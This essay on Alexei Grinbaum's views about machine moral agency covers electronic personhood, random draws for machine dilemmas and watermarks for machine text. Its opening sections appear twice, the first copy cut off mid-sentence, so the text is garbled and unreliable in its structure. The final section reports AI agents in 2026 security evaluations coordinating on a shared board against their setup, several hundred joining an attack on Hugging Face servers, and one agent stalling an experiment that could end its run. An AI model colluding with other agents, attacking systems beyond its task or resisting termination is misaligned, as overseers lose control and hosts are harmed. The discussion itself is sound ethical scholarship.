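# Alexei Grinbaum on the moral agency and moral status of AI systems

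## Who is Alexei Grinbaum, and what does he ask about machines and morality?

Alexei Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher who works near Paris at CEA-Saclay, a centre of the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). Since 2017 he has argued that machines should stay outside moral judgement. He holds that people should neither blame nor praise a robot, a self-driving car or a chatbot, and that those who design, deploy and supervise such systems must answer for any harm that results. Much of the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how to make AI systems behave well. Grinbaum asks the prior question of whether a machine should count as something that can behave well or badly.

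### Career and works

Grinbaum's background is in quantum information theory, the study of how quantum systems store and process information. A biography from CCNE, France's ethics committee for the life and health sciences, lists the foundations of quantum theory as his main interest and LARSIM, the philosophy of science group at Saclay, as his affiliation. According to *Conférence « Les robots et le mal » d'Alexei Grinbaum*, MIAI Grenoble Alpes' notice for a talk he gave in January 2020, he has been interested in the ethics of technology since 2003, and this interest has covered nanotechnology, robotics and AI.

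He also sits on committees that advise on these matters. His biography in *et le nombre s'est fait verbe* (2025), a lecture announcement from the École normale supérieure (ENS), lists him as chair of the CEA's Operational Digital Ethics Committee and a member of CCNEN, the national digital ethics committee. ActuIA's *Claude Kirchner takes the helm of the National Digital Ethics Advisory Committee* reports that CCNEN took over from a pilot committee, CNPEN, which then prime minister Édouard Philippe set up in 2019. Grinbaum also served on the pilot committee and on CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of digital research, where his colleagues included the roboticist Raja Chatila and the computer scientist Laurence Devillers.

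Grinbaum coordinates AIOLIA, his main current European project, which is funded by the European Commission. In PASC26's *Plenary Sessions*, a 2026 conference programme, he says that more than 200 documents already set out values and principles for AI. He says AIOLIA's researchers have studied cases from several industries to find out what these principles mean in practice and where they conflict.

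His view of machines and morality runs through these texts:

- Grinbaum (2017), in *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* ("Deliver the computer from evil"), a lecture of 19 June 2017, compared learning machines with informers and demons, and proposed that a machine facing a moral dilemma should draw lots, that is, let chance choose.
- "The responsibility of calculating beings" (2017) and "Against transparency: The value of randomness in machine ethics" (2018) are articles in the *Revue française d'éthique appliquée*, a French journal of applied ethics, as Cairn.info's *Alexei Grinbaum* records. "Chance as a Value for Artificial Intelligence" (2018) carried the case for chance to an English-language journal.
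- Grinbaum (2019), in *Les robots et le mal* ("Robots and evil"), a short book of 212 pages, set out the argument at length. Before publication it had the livelier title *Satanas Ex Machina*, under which Orange's *Randomness*, an interview with him, announced it. The 2018 French article summarises its position.
- *Parole de machines* ("The speech of machines", 2023) is his book on machines that talk. By his own later account, it argues that AI agents have no phenomenal self, meaning no subject that experiences anything.
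- Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, interpreted the behaviour of AI agents that shared a message board as the birth of a social order, one with authority over its members but no responsibility.

### Three questions about one accident

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a street in an Arizona town. In its summary of Grinbaum's 2019 book, the publisher calls this the first pedestrian death caused by an algorithm and asks who is responsible. People who ask this are often asking at least three different questions at once.

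A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong, and whom they can blame or praise for them. Moral status is the standing of a being that others can wrong, so that they owe it something; philosophers also call a being with this standing a moral patient. Responsibility means being the one who must answer for an action and its results. (Legal liability, the duty that a court can impose to pay damages or take a punishment, is a further matter, and the law may place it on someone who did nothing blameworthy.)

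A motorist who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian has done wrong and must answer for it. An angry crowd could also wrong the motorist, so the same person has moral agency, responsibility and moral status. If a toddler left alone in a parked car releases the handbrake and the car rolls into somebody, the toddler has full moral status, but it would be unreasonable to call the toddler wicked, and the parent has to answer for what happened.

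If a passer-by kicks the door of a self-driving car, most people would say that the passer-by has wronged the owner and not the car, which is a judgment about moral status. Whether the car did something wrong when it failed to brake is a question about moral agency. Whether the engineers, the company or the person in the driving seat must answer for the failure is a question about responsibility. One can settle that question in full while denying the car both agency and status, and Grinbaum takes a position of this kind.

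Other combinations of moral agency and moral status are at least conceivable. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system has an ethics of its own when moral reasoning, intentionality and reflection together explain its moral activity better than external training or rules do. It argues that none of these capacities logically requires consciousness, since one can imagine a "philosophical zombie", physically identical to a human but without any experience, that has them all. If moral status depends on being able to feel, an AI system with these capacities but no consciousness might come close to being a moral agent without having moral status. *Meta-ethics and AI* leaves open whether a "complete" moral agent would need consciousness.

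Grinbaum would object earlier than that, at the step from capacities to blame. Responsibility, Grinbaum writes in the 2026 paper, is "not simply another capability" that turns up once a system is complex enough; it belongs to practices of resolving conflicts and passing judgement. If he is right, no test of a machine's abilities could show that the machine is responsible, however well it did. This seems to me the most important claim in his whole position, and

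## Who is Alexei Grinbaum, and what does he ask about machines and morality?

Alexei Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher who works near Paris at CEA-Saclay, a centre of the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). Since 2017 he has argued that machines should stay outside moral judgement. He thinks people should neither blame nor praise a robot, a self-driving car or a chatbot, and that those who design, deploy and supervise such systems must answer for the harm they cause. Grinbaum asks whether a machine should count as something that can behave well or badly at all. This question comes before much of the work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), which is about how to make AI systems behave well.

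### Career and works

Grinbaum's background is in quantum information theory, the study of how quantum systems store and process information. According to his biography from CCNE, France's ethics committee for the life and health sciences, his main interest is the foundations of quantum theory, and he belongs to LARSIM, the philosophy of science group at Saclay. He has been interested in the ethics of technology since 2003, and his interest has covered nanotechnology and robotics as well as AI, according to *Conférence « Les robots et le mal » d'Alexei Grinbaum*, MIAI Grenoble Alpes' notice for a talk he gave in January 2020.

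He also advises on these matters as chair of the CEA's Operational Digital Ethics Committee and a member of CCNEN, the national digital ethics committee, according to the speaker's biography in *et le nombre s'est fait verbe* (2025), a lecture announcement from the École normale supérieure (ENS). ActuIA's *Claude Kirchner takes the helm of the National Digital Ethics Advisory Committee* reports that CCNEN took over from a pilot committee, CNPEN, which the then prime minister Édouard Philippe set up in 2019. Grinbaum also served on the pilot committee and on CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of digital research, where the roboticist Raja Chatila and the computer scientist Laurence Devillers were his colleagues.

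He coordinates AIOLIA, a European Commission-funded project on the ethics of AI in human cognition and behaviour. According to PASC26's *Plenary Sessions*, a 2026 conference programme, more than 200 documents already set out values and principles for AI, and AIOLIA's researchers have studied cases from several industries to learn what those principles mean in practice and where they conflict.

His view of machines and morality runs through these texts:

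- Grinbaum (2017), in *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* ("Deliver the computer from evil"), a lecture of 19 June 2017, compared learning machines with informers and demons, and proposed that a machine facing a moral dilemma should draw lots, that is, let chance choose.
- "The responsibility of calculating beings" (2017) and "Against transparency: The value of randomness in machine ethics" (2018) are articles in a French journal of applied ethics, as Cairn.info's *Alexei Grinbaum* records. "Chance as a Value for Artificial Intelligence" (2018) carried the case for chance to an English-language journal.
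- Grinbaum (2019), in *Les robots et le mal* ("Robots and evil"), a book of 212 pages, set out the argument at length. Before publication it had the livelier title *Satanas Ex Machina*, under which Orange's *Randomness*, an interview with him, announced it. The 2018 French article summarises its position.
- *Parole de machines* ("The speech of machines", 2023) is his book on machines that talk. By his own later account, it argues that AI agents have no phenomenal self, meaning no subject that experiences anything.
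- Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, interpreted the behaviour of AI agents that shared a message board as the birth of a social order, one with authority over its members but no responsibility.

### Three questions about one accident

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a street in an Arizona town. In its summary of Grinbaum's 2019 book, the publisher calls this the first pedestrian death caused by an algorithm, then asks who is responsible. That question often combines three different ones.

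A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong, and whom they can blame or praise for them. Moral status is the standing of a being that others can wrong, so that they owe it something; philosophers also call a being with this standing a moral patient. Responsibility means being the one who must answer for an action and its results. (Legal liability, the duty that a court can impose to pay damages or take a punishment, is a further matter, and the law may place it on someone who did nothing blameworthy.)

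A motorist who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian has done wrong, must answer for it, and could also be wronged, for instance by an angry crowd. These three things don't always apply to the same person. If a toddler left alone in a parked car releases the handbrake and the car rolls into somebody, the toddler has full moral status, but nobody sensible calls the toddler wicked, and the parent has to answer for what happened.

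If a passer-by kicks the door of a self-driving car, most people would say that the passer-by has wronged the owner and not the car, which is a judgment about moral status. Whether the car did something wrong when it failed to brake is a question about moral agency. Whether the engineers, the company or the person in the driving seat is responsible for that failure is a separate question, and one can settle it fully while denying the car both agency and status. This is roughly Grinbaum's position.

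*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system has an ethics of its own when moral reasoning, intentionality and reflection together explain its moral activity better than training or external rules do. The paper argues that none of these capacities logically requires consciousness, since one can imagine a "philosophical zombie", physically identical to a human but without any experience, that has them all. If moral status depends on being able to feel, such a system might be a moral agent without moral status. The paper leaves open whether a "complete" moral agent would need consciousness.

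Grinbaum objects to an earlier step, the one from capacities to blame. In the 2026 paper, he writes that responsibility is "not simply another capability" that appears once a system is complex enough, but belongs to practices of resolving conflicts and passing judgement. If he is right, no test of a machine's abilities could show that the machine is responsible. But practices change, and if courts and the public began treating robots as culprits, someone who bases responsibility on practice would need a further reason to call them mistaken. European politicians had just raised such a change for discussion when Grinbaum gave his 2017 lecture.

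### Electronic persons

In its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool, and the harder it becomes to trace damage to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen it. The law of damages might then leave the victim with nobody to claim from. Parliament asked the European Commission to study six remedies. Five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for at least the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

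That phrase made the resolution famous, but the rest of it is much more cautious. The European Parliament also held that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot, and that the longer someone has trained a robot, the greater their share of responsibility should be. Its draft code of conduct for engineers treats humans as the responsible agents. Parliament only asked the Commission for a proposal and did not make any robot a person.

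France already had a more developed version of the idea. In the two-page *Charte des droits des robots*, the lawyer Alain Bensoussan (2015) gave every robot a legal personality, with a name, an identification number, its own capital and a legal representative. Five years later, he argued more forcefully in a piece published by Lexing (2020) that robots are subjects of law, not objects, because they perceive their surroundings and make decisions that nobody dictated to them. In an interview published by his law firm, Alain Bensoussan Avocats (2020), he compared robots with companies and with the rivers to which New Zealand and India have given legal personality. He found it hard to imagine that robots would have fewer rights than certain rivers.

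The opposition was also partly French. In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics backed it, saying that electronic personhood would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). They thought science fiction had distorted the Parliament's picture of robots.

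Legal personality is separate from moral agency. The river is the clearest example, since it can have rights and a guardian to defend them in court but cannot do wrong. Lawmakers can give legal personality to anything they find it useful to attach rights, property or debts to, but no statute could make a car capable of guilt. Bensoussan's own charter also keeps the two separate. The robot has its capital, but the law presumes that the user is responsible for what the robot does, followed by the makers and the owner. One could therefore accept electronic persons as an accounting arrangement and still agree with Grinbaum that machines are not moral agents.

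Grinbaum argues against the inference that because a system acted without a human stepping in, perhaps the system should bear the responsibility. In the 2026 paper, he cites the 2017 resolution and a book on robot law that Bensoussan co-wrote as examples of this temptation. The criticism fits Bensoussan's 2020 argument well, since Bensoussan does reason from a system's independent decisions to its status as a subject of law. It fits the Parliament less well, because its members described a robot's autonomy as purely technological and were looking for someone to compensate the victim rather than someone to blame.

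### Melodies, informers and angels

Unusually for a physicist, Grinbaum draws on old stories in his arguments. He has little faith in inventing a new ethics for each new technology. In a text on the responsibility of researchers, Grinbaum (2015) warned that a wholly new kind of responsibility would leave people among the ruins of the old ethical concepts with no obvious path to take. In the Orange interview, he added that the philosopher Hans Jonas had searched for such a new ethics for years without finding it. Grinbaum prefers to look for themes that earlier generations have worked through.

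He calls such a theme a motif, and he introduced the word in the 2017 lecture by comparing it to a melody. A listener who has only ever heard the piano can still recognise a melody played on a violin, though the sound is different. Grinbaum argued that one function or relation can similarly recur in a myth and in a computer system. To find it, one sets aside the particular qualities of each, such as the system's hardware and the myth's characters, until only the functional relation remains. He called identifying science with myth "a very bad idea", but said that studying them together can be fruitful.

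His main example in the lecture comes from the ancient Greek writer Philostratus's life of the holy man Apollonius of Tyana. Apollonius is in a Roman prison with men whom informers have denounced for things they might do in future. One is a rich man from Cilicia, accused because his wealth would help a plot against the emperor if he ever decided to start one. Another had planted fruit trees and vines on a small island, and the informers assume that people who hide on islands generally have something to hide. The informers reason in conditionals, and they use what is true of rich men or island-dwellers in general to accuse one particular man. Grinbaum says a learning machine does the same, point by point. It finds correlations in a large body of data, then gives a result about a single case without a causal explanation. The human user takes the correlation for a hidden cause.

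Grinbaum turns to angels and demons for a similar reason. In his reading of the Bible, they are defined by their functions and are not persons. Some make war, some teach people a craft, and one accuses. The Hebrew *ha-satan* has a definite article and means "the accuser", so it describes a role before it becomes a name. The comparison gives Grinbaum a way to describe what a machine does in human affairs without supposing that it has a personality or makes moral choices. The 2026 paper states that the comparison is "not an identity of substances", that an AI agent is not an angel, and that ancient stories do not predict technology.

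A comparison of this kind can make the stakes clearer, since the word "informer" conveys that somebody may go to prison better than bland words like "prediction" and "recommendation" do. It can also point to questions that others have already thought hard about. Medieval theologians had to ask how minds without bodies communicate, whether they obey commands and whether they form hierarchies, and Grinbaum notes that these questions are newly relevant to AI agents.

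This method of comparison proves rather little by itself, because much depends on how one describes the two sides. An actuary also reasons in conditionals from statistics about groups, but people don't regard actuaries as demons. Grinbaum has a partial reply, since in the lecture a machine incurs judgement as an informer only when it becomes involved in a human conflict. But then the argument depends in good part on the conflict and the people in it. An engineer would also need a separate moral premise to get from a story to a decision about what to build. And because the method considers only the machine's function, it cannot show whether the machine feels anything, which many philosophers would use to settle its moral status.

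So Grinbaum also needs to make claims about the machines themselves. His central claim in the lecture is that a learning system picks up the words "good" and "evil" from human sentences without knowing good and evil. That was easier to accept in 2017 than it is now that language models can argue about ethics at length. Anyone who accepts the criteria in *Meta-ethics and AI* would want to examine the models' reasoning before dismissing it as vocabulary. Grinbaum worries about projection, the human habit of reading intention, feeling or guilt into a machine. This habit is very hard to avoid because the machine learns from human data and imitates it.

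According to the publisher's summary of Grinbaum's 2019 book, the goal is to keep AI from replacing humans as moral agents, not to make it benevolent. He told Orange that good and bad should remain "purely human concepts" and that machines should not become moral agents.

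## Why would he let chance decide a machine's moral dilemmas?

Between 2017 and 2019, Grinbaum argued that designers should keep machines outside moral judgement by having them draw lots when they face a moral dilemma. He proposed this in the 2017 lecture, then defended it in "Chance as a Value for Artificial Intelligence", "Against transparency" and *Les robots et le mal*. He means the title "Against transparency" literally. In an abstract for his 2020 talk, published by MIAI Grenoble Alpes, he says that machine ethics needs a way to take an AI system out of human judgement, and that more opacity, through randomness, can provide it. In the publisher's summary of his book, the claim is stronger: only chance, present from the design stage, can free the machine from the responsibility that people want to put on it.

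### From the informer to the dice

Grinbaum's argument begins with human conflict. When a robot assistant breaks someone's arm, a chatbot insults a user or gives terrible advice, or a car gets into an accident, people look for somebody to judge. Outside such situations, he says, people often don't notice that a machine has informed on someone, and think it has simply helped them find meaning in some data.

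In a conflict, the machine acts as an informer (in Latin, *delator*) without choosing a side. Grinbaum adds that a learning system has no criterion of truth of its own. A chatbot repeats what people have said somewhere, true or false, and the algorithms that spread fake news on social networks did their job "well" in this sense. He compares this to the Gospel of John, in which the devil is the father of lies because there is no truth in him. So a machine drawn into a human quarrel seems bound to end up on the side of evil without having made a wicked choice.

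Grinbaum thinks this verdict is a mistake, since the machine processes "good" and "evil" only as words. But he doesn't expect people to stop projecting guilt onto it just because a philosopher points out the mistake.

In the interview with Orange, Grinbaum considers what a programmer could write into the machine instead, either the result of a referendum on who should die in an accident or a function to optimise. The function would need a weight for each value, say from 1 to 10, but he says a conflict of values is much deeper than "7 > 4". He says he doesn't know whether justice is more important than freedom, and that he decides by context and instinct. He also doubts that any rule fixed in advance could satisfy people, because they judge an act partly by consequences that nobody can yet see. In the lecture, he says more bluntly that people refuse to rank certain values, so demanding that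 a computer system contain the ranking is demanding the impossible.

The remaining option is a random draw, which Grinbaum calls the only procedure that is neither good nor bad. A machine inevitably learns from biased human data, but a draw at the moment of decision can cut the connection between that data and the result. It also keeps people from taking the machine's answer as an absolute judgement. Grinbaum says the designer should add some chance to the machine's imitation of people to make it explicitly "non-omniscient".

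### Joshua and Achan

He takes his precedent from a story in the Book of Joshua, with an addition from the Talmud. The Israelites have taken Jericho, and God has forbidden them to keep anything they found there. They then lose a battle against the small town of Ai. God tells Joshua, their leader, that somebody has broken the ban and must be burned for it. In the Talmud's version, Joshua asks for the name. God answers, "But am I an informer?" (the Aramaic text uses the Latin word *delator*, spelled in Hebrew letters), and tells him to cast lots.

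The lots point to a man called Achan, who protests. What if they had fallen on Joshua? Joshua begs him to confess, because the tribes will soon divide the promised land by lot as well. Achan confesses at once. As Grinbaum reads it, Achan has understood that the stake is trust in the procedure and not his own life. (His life was also very much at stake.)

In the story, God knows who did it but declines to say, leaving the accusation to a human procedure so as to stay out of human judgement. Grinbaum wants designers to give machines a similar distance from human judgement. The story also shows the role of trust. A draw settles a dispute only if people accept it when it goes against them, and they have more reason to accept it if they will need the same procedure again.

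The story has serious problems as a model for a self-driving car, however. Achan was guilty, while a car's draw would pick a victim who has done nothing. The lots are also hardly neutral chance, since according to Proverbs, God decides how a lot falls. People who believed this had a reason to trust the result that no passenger in a car has. Frédéric Serval, who managed a data analysis department at LEGO and interviewed Grinbaum for Orange, raised a version of this worry by asking whether people should relate to machines as the Talmud's Jews related to God, given that the machines only pretend to do what they cannot do.

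### Five people or one

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Grinbaum's. A car's brakes have failed, and it must hit either a group of five people or one person standing alone. Under a rule that minimises deaths, the car always hits the person standing alone. Under a fair draw, five people die half the time and one person dies the other half, an average of three deaths per accident. Over a hundred such accidents, 100 people would die under the rule and about 300 under the draw.

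A draw need not be fair in this sense. Designers could give each of the six people one ticket and spare the side whose ticket is drawn, so the group of five would have a five-in-six chance of surviving.

| Procedure | Chance that the one dies | Chance that each of the five dies | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| One ticket per person | 83% | 17% | 1.67 |
| Fair draw | 50% | 50% | 3 |

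In the lecture, Grinbaum says that leaving the choice to chance is the only ethically acceptable strategy, even when the tracks have unequal numbers of pedestrians on them. So he has to accept some extra deaths, an average of two more per accident with a fair draw.

In return, nobody has written into the car that five lives outweigh one, and nobody can say that the car picked out the lone pedestrian. That pedestrian also gets an even chance of survival instead of none, which many people would find the draw's most attractive feature. The philosopher John Taurek argued along these lines in 1977, saying that if he had a drug that could save either one person or five others, he might toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. His argument is about what we owe to the people in danger, whereas Grinbaum wants to remove the machine from "the field of ethical judgement", as he told Orange. Someone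 who cares about fairness to the victims has to care about the odds, but Grinbaum's aim seems to be met by any draw that stops people from treating the machine as a moral agent.

His claim that people refuse to rank lives is also too strong. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million data points on imaginary accidents with self-driving cars. Players generally preferred to save many people over few, and younger people over older ones. LaCroix warns against treating such answers as moral facts, because they only measure opinion, and Grinbaum could say the same. But he still couldn't claim that people have no ranking. He would have to argue that their ranking is wrong, or that nobody should build it into a machine, and both are hard to argue when the choice is between saving five people and saving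 one.

His case is much stronger when the numbers are equal. If the car must hit one of two strangers, choosing at random adds no deaths, and any rule that did better than chance at picking the "right" one would have to use age, sex, wealth or something equally ugly. A German ethics commission reached a compatible position in 2017. As CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021) summarizes it, the commission wanted designers to avoid dilemmas as far as possible and, where they could not, to make no distinction between persons. CNPEN, the committee on which Grinbaum sat, discussed the dilemma but made no recommendation.

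### Does the chance have to be real?

Serval's technical objection was that computers don't produce true randomness. A program calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence again, even on another machine. The draw would then have a cause, and somebody could in principle have known the result. Grinbaum told Orange that Serge Abiteboul, a computer scientist and member of the French Academy of Sciences, had made a similar point to him. According to Grinbaum, Abiteboul thinks the proposal works only with fundamental and irreducible randomness, for example from a quantum random number generator.

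Grinbaum, a specialist in quantum information, says the choice only has to look random to users, so it doesn't need a quantum random number generator, although companies already sell them. His example is "undefined behaviour" in programming, where the description of the compiler (the software that turns code into instructions for the machine) doesn't specify what will happen. The programmer doesn't know the result, so it looks like chance.

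This reply fits his aim, because he wants to change how people judge the machine, and they judge by what they believe about it. But the reply also permits too much. A manufacturer could secretly program its cars to always protect the passenger while advertising a fair draw. As long as nobody found out, users would think the choice was random, which would meet Grinbaum's condition as he states it in the interview. The pedestrians would have had no chance of being protected, and the manufacturer would have escaped blame by lying.

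Real Life's essay *Just Randomness?* puts "randomly" in quotation marks when describing how the US Transportation Security Administration selects passengers for extra searches. According to its subtitle, algorithms do not become fairer by becoming more inexplicable. A traveller who believes the selection is random may well submit to the search more calmly, but if the officers are following a profile, this calm only makes the profiling easier.

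Grinbaum could repair his reply by asking for something between Abiteboul's quantum device and the mere appearance of randomness. Nobody, including the manufacturer, should be able to predict or steer the result, and outsiders should be able to check this. A good pseudo-random generator with a protected seed would meet both requirements, and calling its results random would be honest enough for the purpose. Unlike with quantum chance, investigators with a record of the seed could rerun the draw after an accident. The procedure would have to be transparent, even though the outcome would stay opaque beforehand, as Grinbaum wants. That is slightly at odds with a title like "Against transparency", but it fits the story of Achan, who could at least see that there was a draw.

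Being open about the draw would not make it popular. Grinbaum told Orange that when people hear a draw will be used, they find it unacceptable and even unfair, although attitudes are slowly changing. His example was APB and Parcoursup, the French platforms that allocate places in higher education. He agreed that trust is very hard to maintain, and titled a chapter of the book "Never will a throw of die abolish trust". Serval then asked whether people would rebel against machines that acted as the Fates. Grinbaum replied that he worried more about humans and machines imitating each other, which doesn't answer the question. If students resent losing a university place to a lottery, families are unlikely to be more accepting when a draw leads to a relative's death.

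### Who answers for the draw?

Someone decides to install the draw in the car, decides which situations count as dilemmas, lists the options and sets the odds, and can make any of these decisions badly. If engineers leave "swerve into the wall" off the list, they have protected the passenger before the draw takes place. When they set the odds, they also make the ranking of values that Grinbaum calls impossible. If they give equal odds to saving five people and saving one, they have decided that the number of people doesn't matter, and if they give each person one ticket, they have decided that it matters somewhat.

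Grinbaum had already accepted the premise behind this objection. When Serval pointed out in the Orange interview that a human always defines what an algorithm optimises, he agreed that developers always set these hierarchies of values. Using a draw is also a human choice, so it might clear the machine of blame but not the designer. Similarly, a hospital manager who made doctors roll dice before treating emergencies could not defend the policy by saying that dice are neither good nor bad.

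This need not trouble Grinbaum much, since he holds that people answer for what machines do. Choosing a procedure also differs from choosing a victim. Joshua is answerable for casting lots, but he didn't pick Achan. Similarly, a designer who has a car draw lots between two strangers is answerable for the draw but hasn't chosen which one is hit, as he would have by programming the car to hit the older one. At the end of the lecture, though, Grinbaum says that an engineer doesn't necessarily control the object he has made, and that it is good to leave it some chance. A company could use that claim to deny responsibility, but deliberately giving up control is still a decision, and the engineer has to answer for it.

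A deeper difficulty is that the machine may not be guilty in the first place. If a learning system doesn't know good and evil, it is innocent however it decides, so a car that always minimises deaths is no more guilty than one that draws lots. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that an action is free, in the sense that matters for responsibility, because it is the agent's own, not because it is unpredictable. By this standard, randomness can't make a machine responsible, nor can it excuse a responsible being, such as a driver who tosses a coin to decide whom to run over.

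The draw could therefore work only by weakening the habit of projection in the people who judge the machine. Whether it would is a question for psychologists, and Grinbaum supports the idea with stories rather than experiments. Changing the vocabulary may not achieve much, but it is a safer remedy because it wouldn't cause any deaths. CNPEN objects to stories in which a car "chooses" to run over one person rather than another, and recommends that regulations stop using the term "autonomous vehicle" and refer to vehicles with automated driving instead.

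Most accidents would not call for a random draw anyway. Grinbaum told Orange that the trolley problem is a model and that a real car has little time and limited data. In the 2018 Arizona accident, for example, the car's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road, as a vehicle, a person or another object, according to LaCroix. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car faced no dilemma for chance to resolve. Drawing lots would not have helped settle who was responsible for her death either, because that depended on how the car was tested, designed and supervised.

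### Language models already draw lots

Since Grinbaum made his proposal, a kind of random draw has become part of everyday computing. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Keshet explains, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, and the program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. Chatbots may therefore seem to contain the element of chance Grinbaum asked for already.

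But the odds in this draw come from human text. Grinbaum wanted chance to separate the machine's decision from the biases in its data, and sampling carries those biases into the decision as probabilities. Suppose a model must answer the question about the car with a single token, "one" or "five", and after training it gives these answers odds of nine to one. The car will then hit the one person in about nine cases out of ten. Developers can flatten the odds with a setting called temperature, which divides the model's scores before the program turns them into probabilities. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes nine to one into three to one, since the new ratio is the square root of the old. The odds approach equality only as the temperature rises without limit, and a model writing ordinary text would produce gibberish long before then. At a temperature of zero the choice is no longer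 random, because the program always takes the most likely token.

Developers could instead connect the chatbot to a separate random generator with fixed odds and use it whenever a user brings a moral dilemma. This would come closer to Grinbaum's proposal, but somebody would again have to set the odds and decide what counts as a dilemma. Keshet leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions around the model, as Grinbaum would, but for different reasons. Keshet relies on the claim that these models have no intentions or commitments of their own, which philosophers who define such states by what a system does would dispute.

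Sampling also fails Grinbaum's weaker condition, that users should think the choice is random. A chatbot that reaches "hit the one" by sampling will usually justify it in fluent moral language, and few readers would suspect that a random number affected the answer.

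## Do machines that talk and act together become responsible, or gain moral status?

A chatbot that gives moral reasons for its answer sounds like someone who holds them. Besides *Parole de machines*, Grinbaum published "Talking to machines" in the French journal *Études* in September 2023, and Cairn.info lists it as his most viewed article. According to the ENS announcement, his December 2025 lecture there addressed whether talking machines redefine people's relationship to language and to the human condition.

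### Text that seems to have an author

*The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022) is a short paper by Grinbaum and his Saclay colleague Laurynas Adomaitis on why people hear a speaker in machine text. They start from the claim that language models are "asemantic", meaning that they produce words without understanding them. Readers understand the words and tend to imagine a speaker behind them. In one example, a user asked the language model Gopher about the history of Prague Castle. Gopher produced a reply saying that it wasn't sure it had learned this and offering to look it up. The user said "Please do", although Gopher was only generating text that made it seem to search.

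Knowing that the text comes from a machine doesn't prevent this. A man called Joshua talked to a chatbot that imitated his dead girlfriend, Jessica. He knew she was dead, and told the chatbot so, but the conversations still affected him strongly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest that an emotional response is so brief that it suspends the reader's knowledge while it lasts. Their evidence is thin, since the psychology article they cite dates from 1978 and is about projection as a defence mechanism. But Joshua's case is hard to explain if people project only when somebody has fooled them.

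They want every sufficiently long machine-written text to carry a mark of its origin. They base the mark on the "Bible code", a supposed pattern of evenly spaced letters in the book of Genesis that other researchers showed to be a statistical artifact. A language model could produce such a pattern on purpose, for instance by putting an "o" at every 64th character. A 500-word article, or about 3,000 characters, would then contain more than forty of these, far too many to be a coincidence, but a reader who wasn't looking for them wouldn't notice them. A short message would have room for only four or so, and anybody who reworded every line would destroy the pattern.

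Watermarks are an odd remedy for this problem, because if people project onto a machine even when they know it is a machine, a hidden mark can't stop them. It can only help people find out afterwards whether there is a person who can answer for the words, as when a teacher wants to know who wrote an essay or a newspaper reader wants to know whether a journalist stands behind an article. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that watermarks won't keep chatbots from manipulating people's emotions, but they call watermarks a necessary minimum.

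### Could anybody wrong a machine?

Grinbaum has written very little on this, and more about what machines lack. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) contrast AI systems with viruses, which exist without us, and say that AI systems "can be understood as agents only by projection". In the 2026 paper, Grinbaum writes that AI agents lack both the phenomenal self he denied them in *Parole de machines* and the kind of introspection that Augustine practised in his *Confessions*. He says this in a single sentence, to stop readers from seeing altruism in the agents' behaviour.

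These remarks don't contain a doctrine of moral status. A machine without agency could still have moral status, as the toddler in the parked car does. Denying that a machine is a subject of experience comes closer to ruling out moral status, but rules it out only for someone who also holds that nobody can wrong a being without experience. Grinbaum does not say this in the watermark paper or in the 2026 paper, where the possible victims are human.

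Grinbaum's concerns are far from this question, as the use of a medieval legend in the watermark paper shows. In the legend, the prophet Jeremiah builds a perfect speaking golem, an artificial man, which warns him that people will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made the person they meet in the street. When Jeremiah asks what he should do, the golem says, "Undo me". Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that people might take the same advice from a language model as if the model had meant it, not that undoing a speaking creature might wrong it.

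### A society on a message board

In the 2026 paper, Grinbaum discusses machines that talk to each other. He had proposed in his books that such exchanges could give rise to a "Digital City" made up purely of relations. This idea led him to the Jesuit philosopher Francisco Suárez, who wrote that angels have speech so that they can form a political community.

During cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI ran in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began using a shared message board. According to figures Grinbaum takes from an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 later joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

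He explains what happened on the board with self-transcendence, an idea he takes from the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. The members of a group produce an order by interacting, and that order then acts on them as if it came from outside. For example, the first few people at a bus stop form a queue by standing behind each other, but a latecomer finds the queue already there and gets dirty looks for ignoring it.

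On the message board, agents asked for help, answered requests and copied each other's ways of marking messages. Words such as HOLD and VETO acquired settled uses. Later agents inherited these conventions and cited them as reasons for their actions. One agent had promised to join an experiment that could end its own run. Its written reasoning included "We should obey collective", but it then tried to delay. Another agent asked it to "please honor commit", and the first agent's reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

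Grinbaum gives the name "the Board" to the authority that the agents seemed to obey, as distinct from the message board, which was only a place to store messages. He identifies four features:

- The Board was emergent, since nobody had set up a higher-level agent of this kind.
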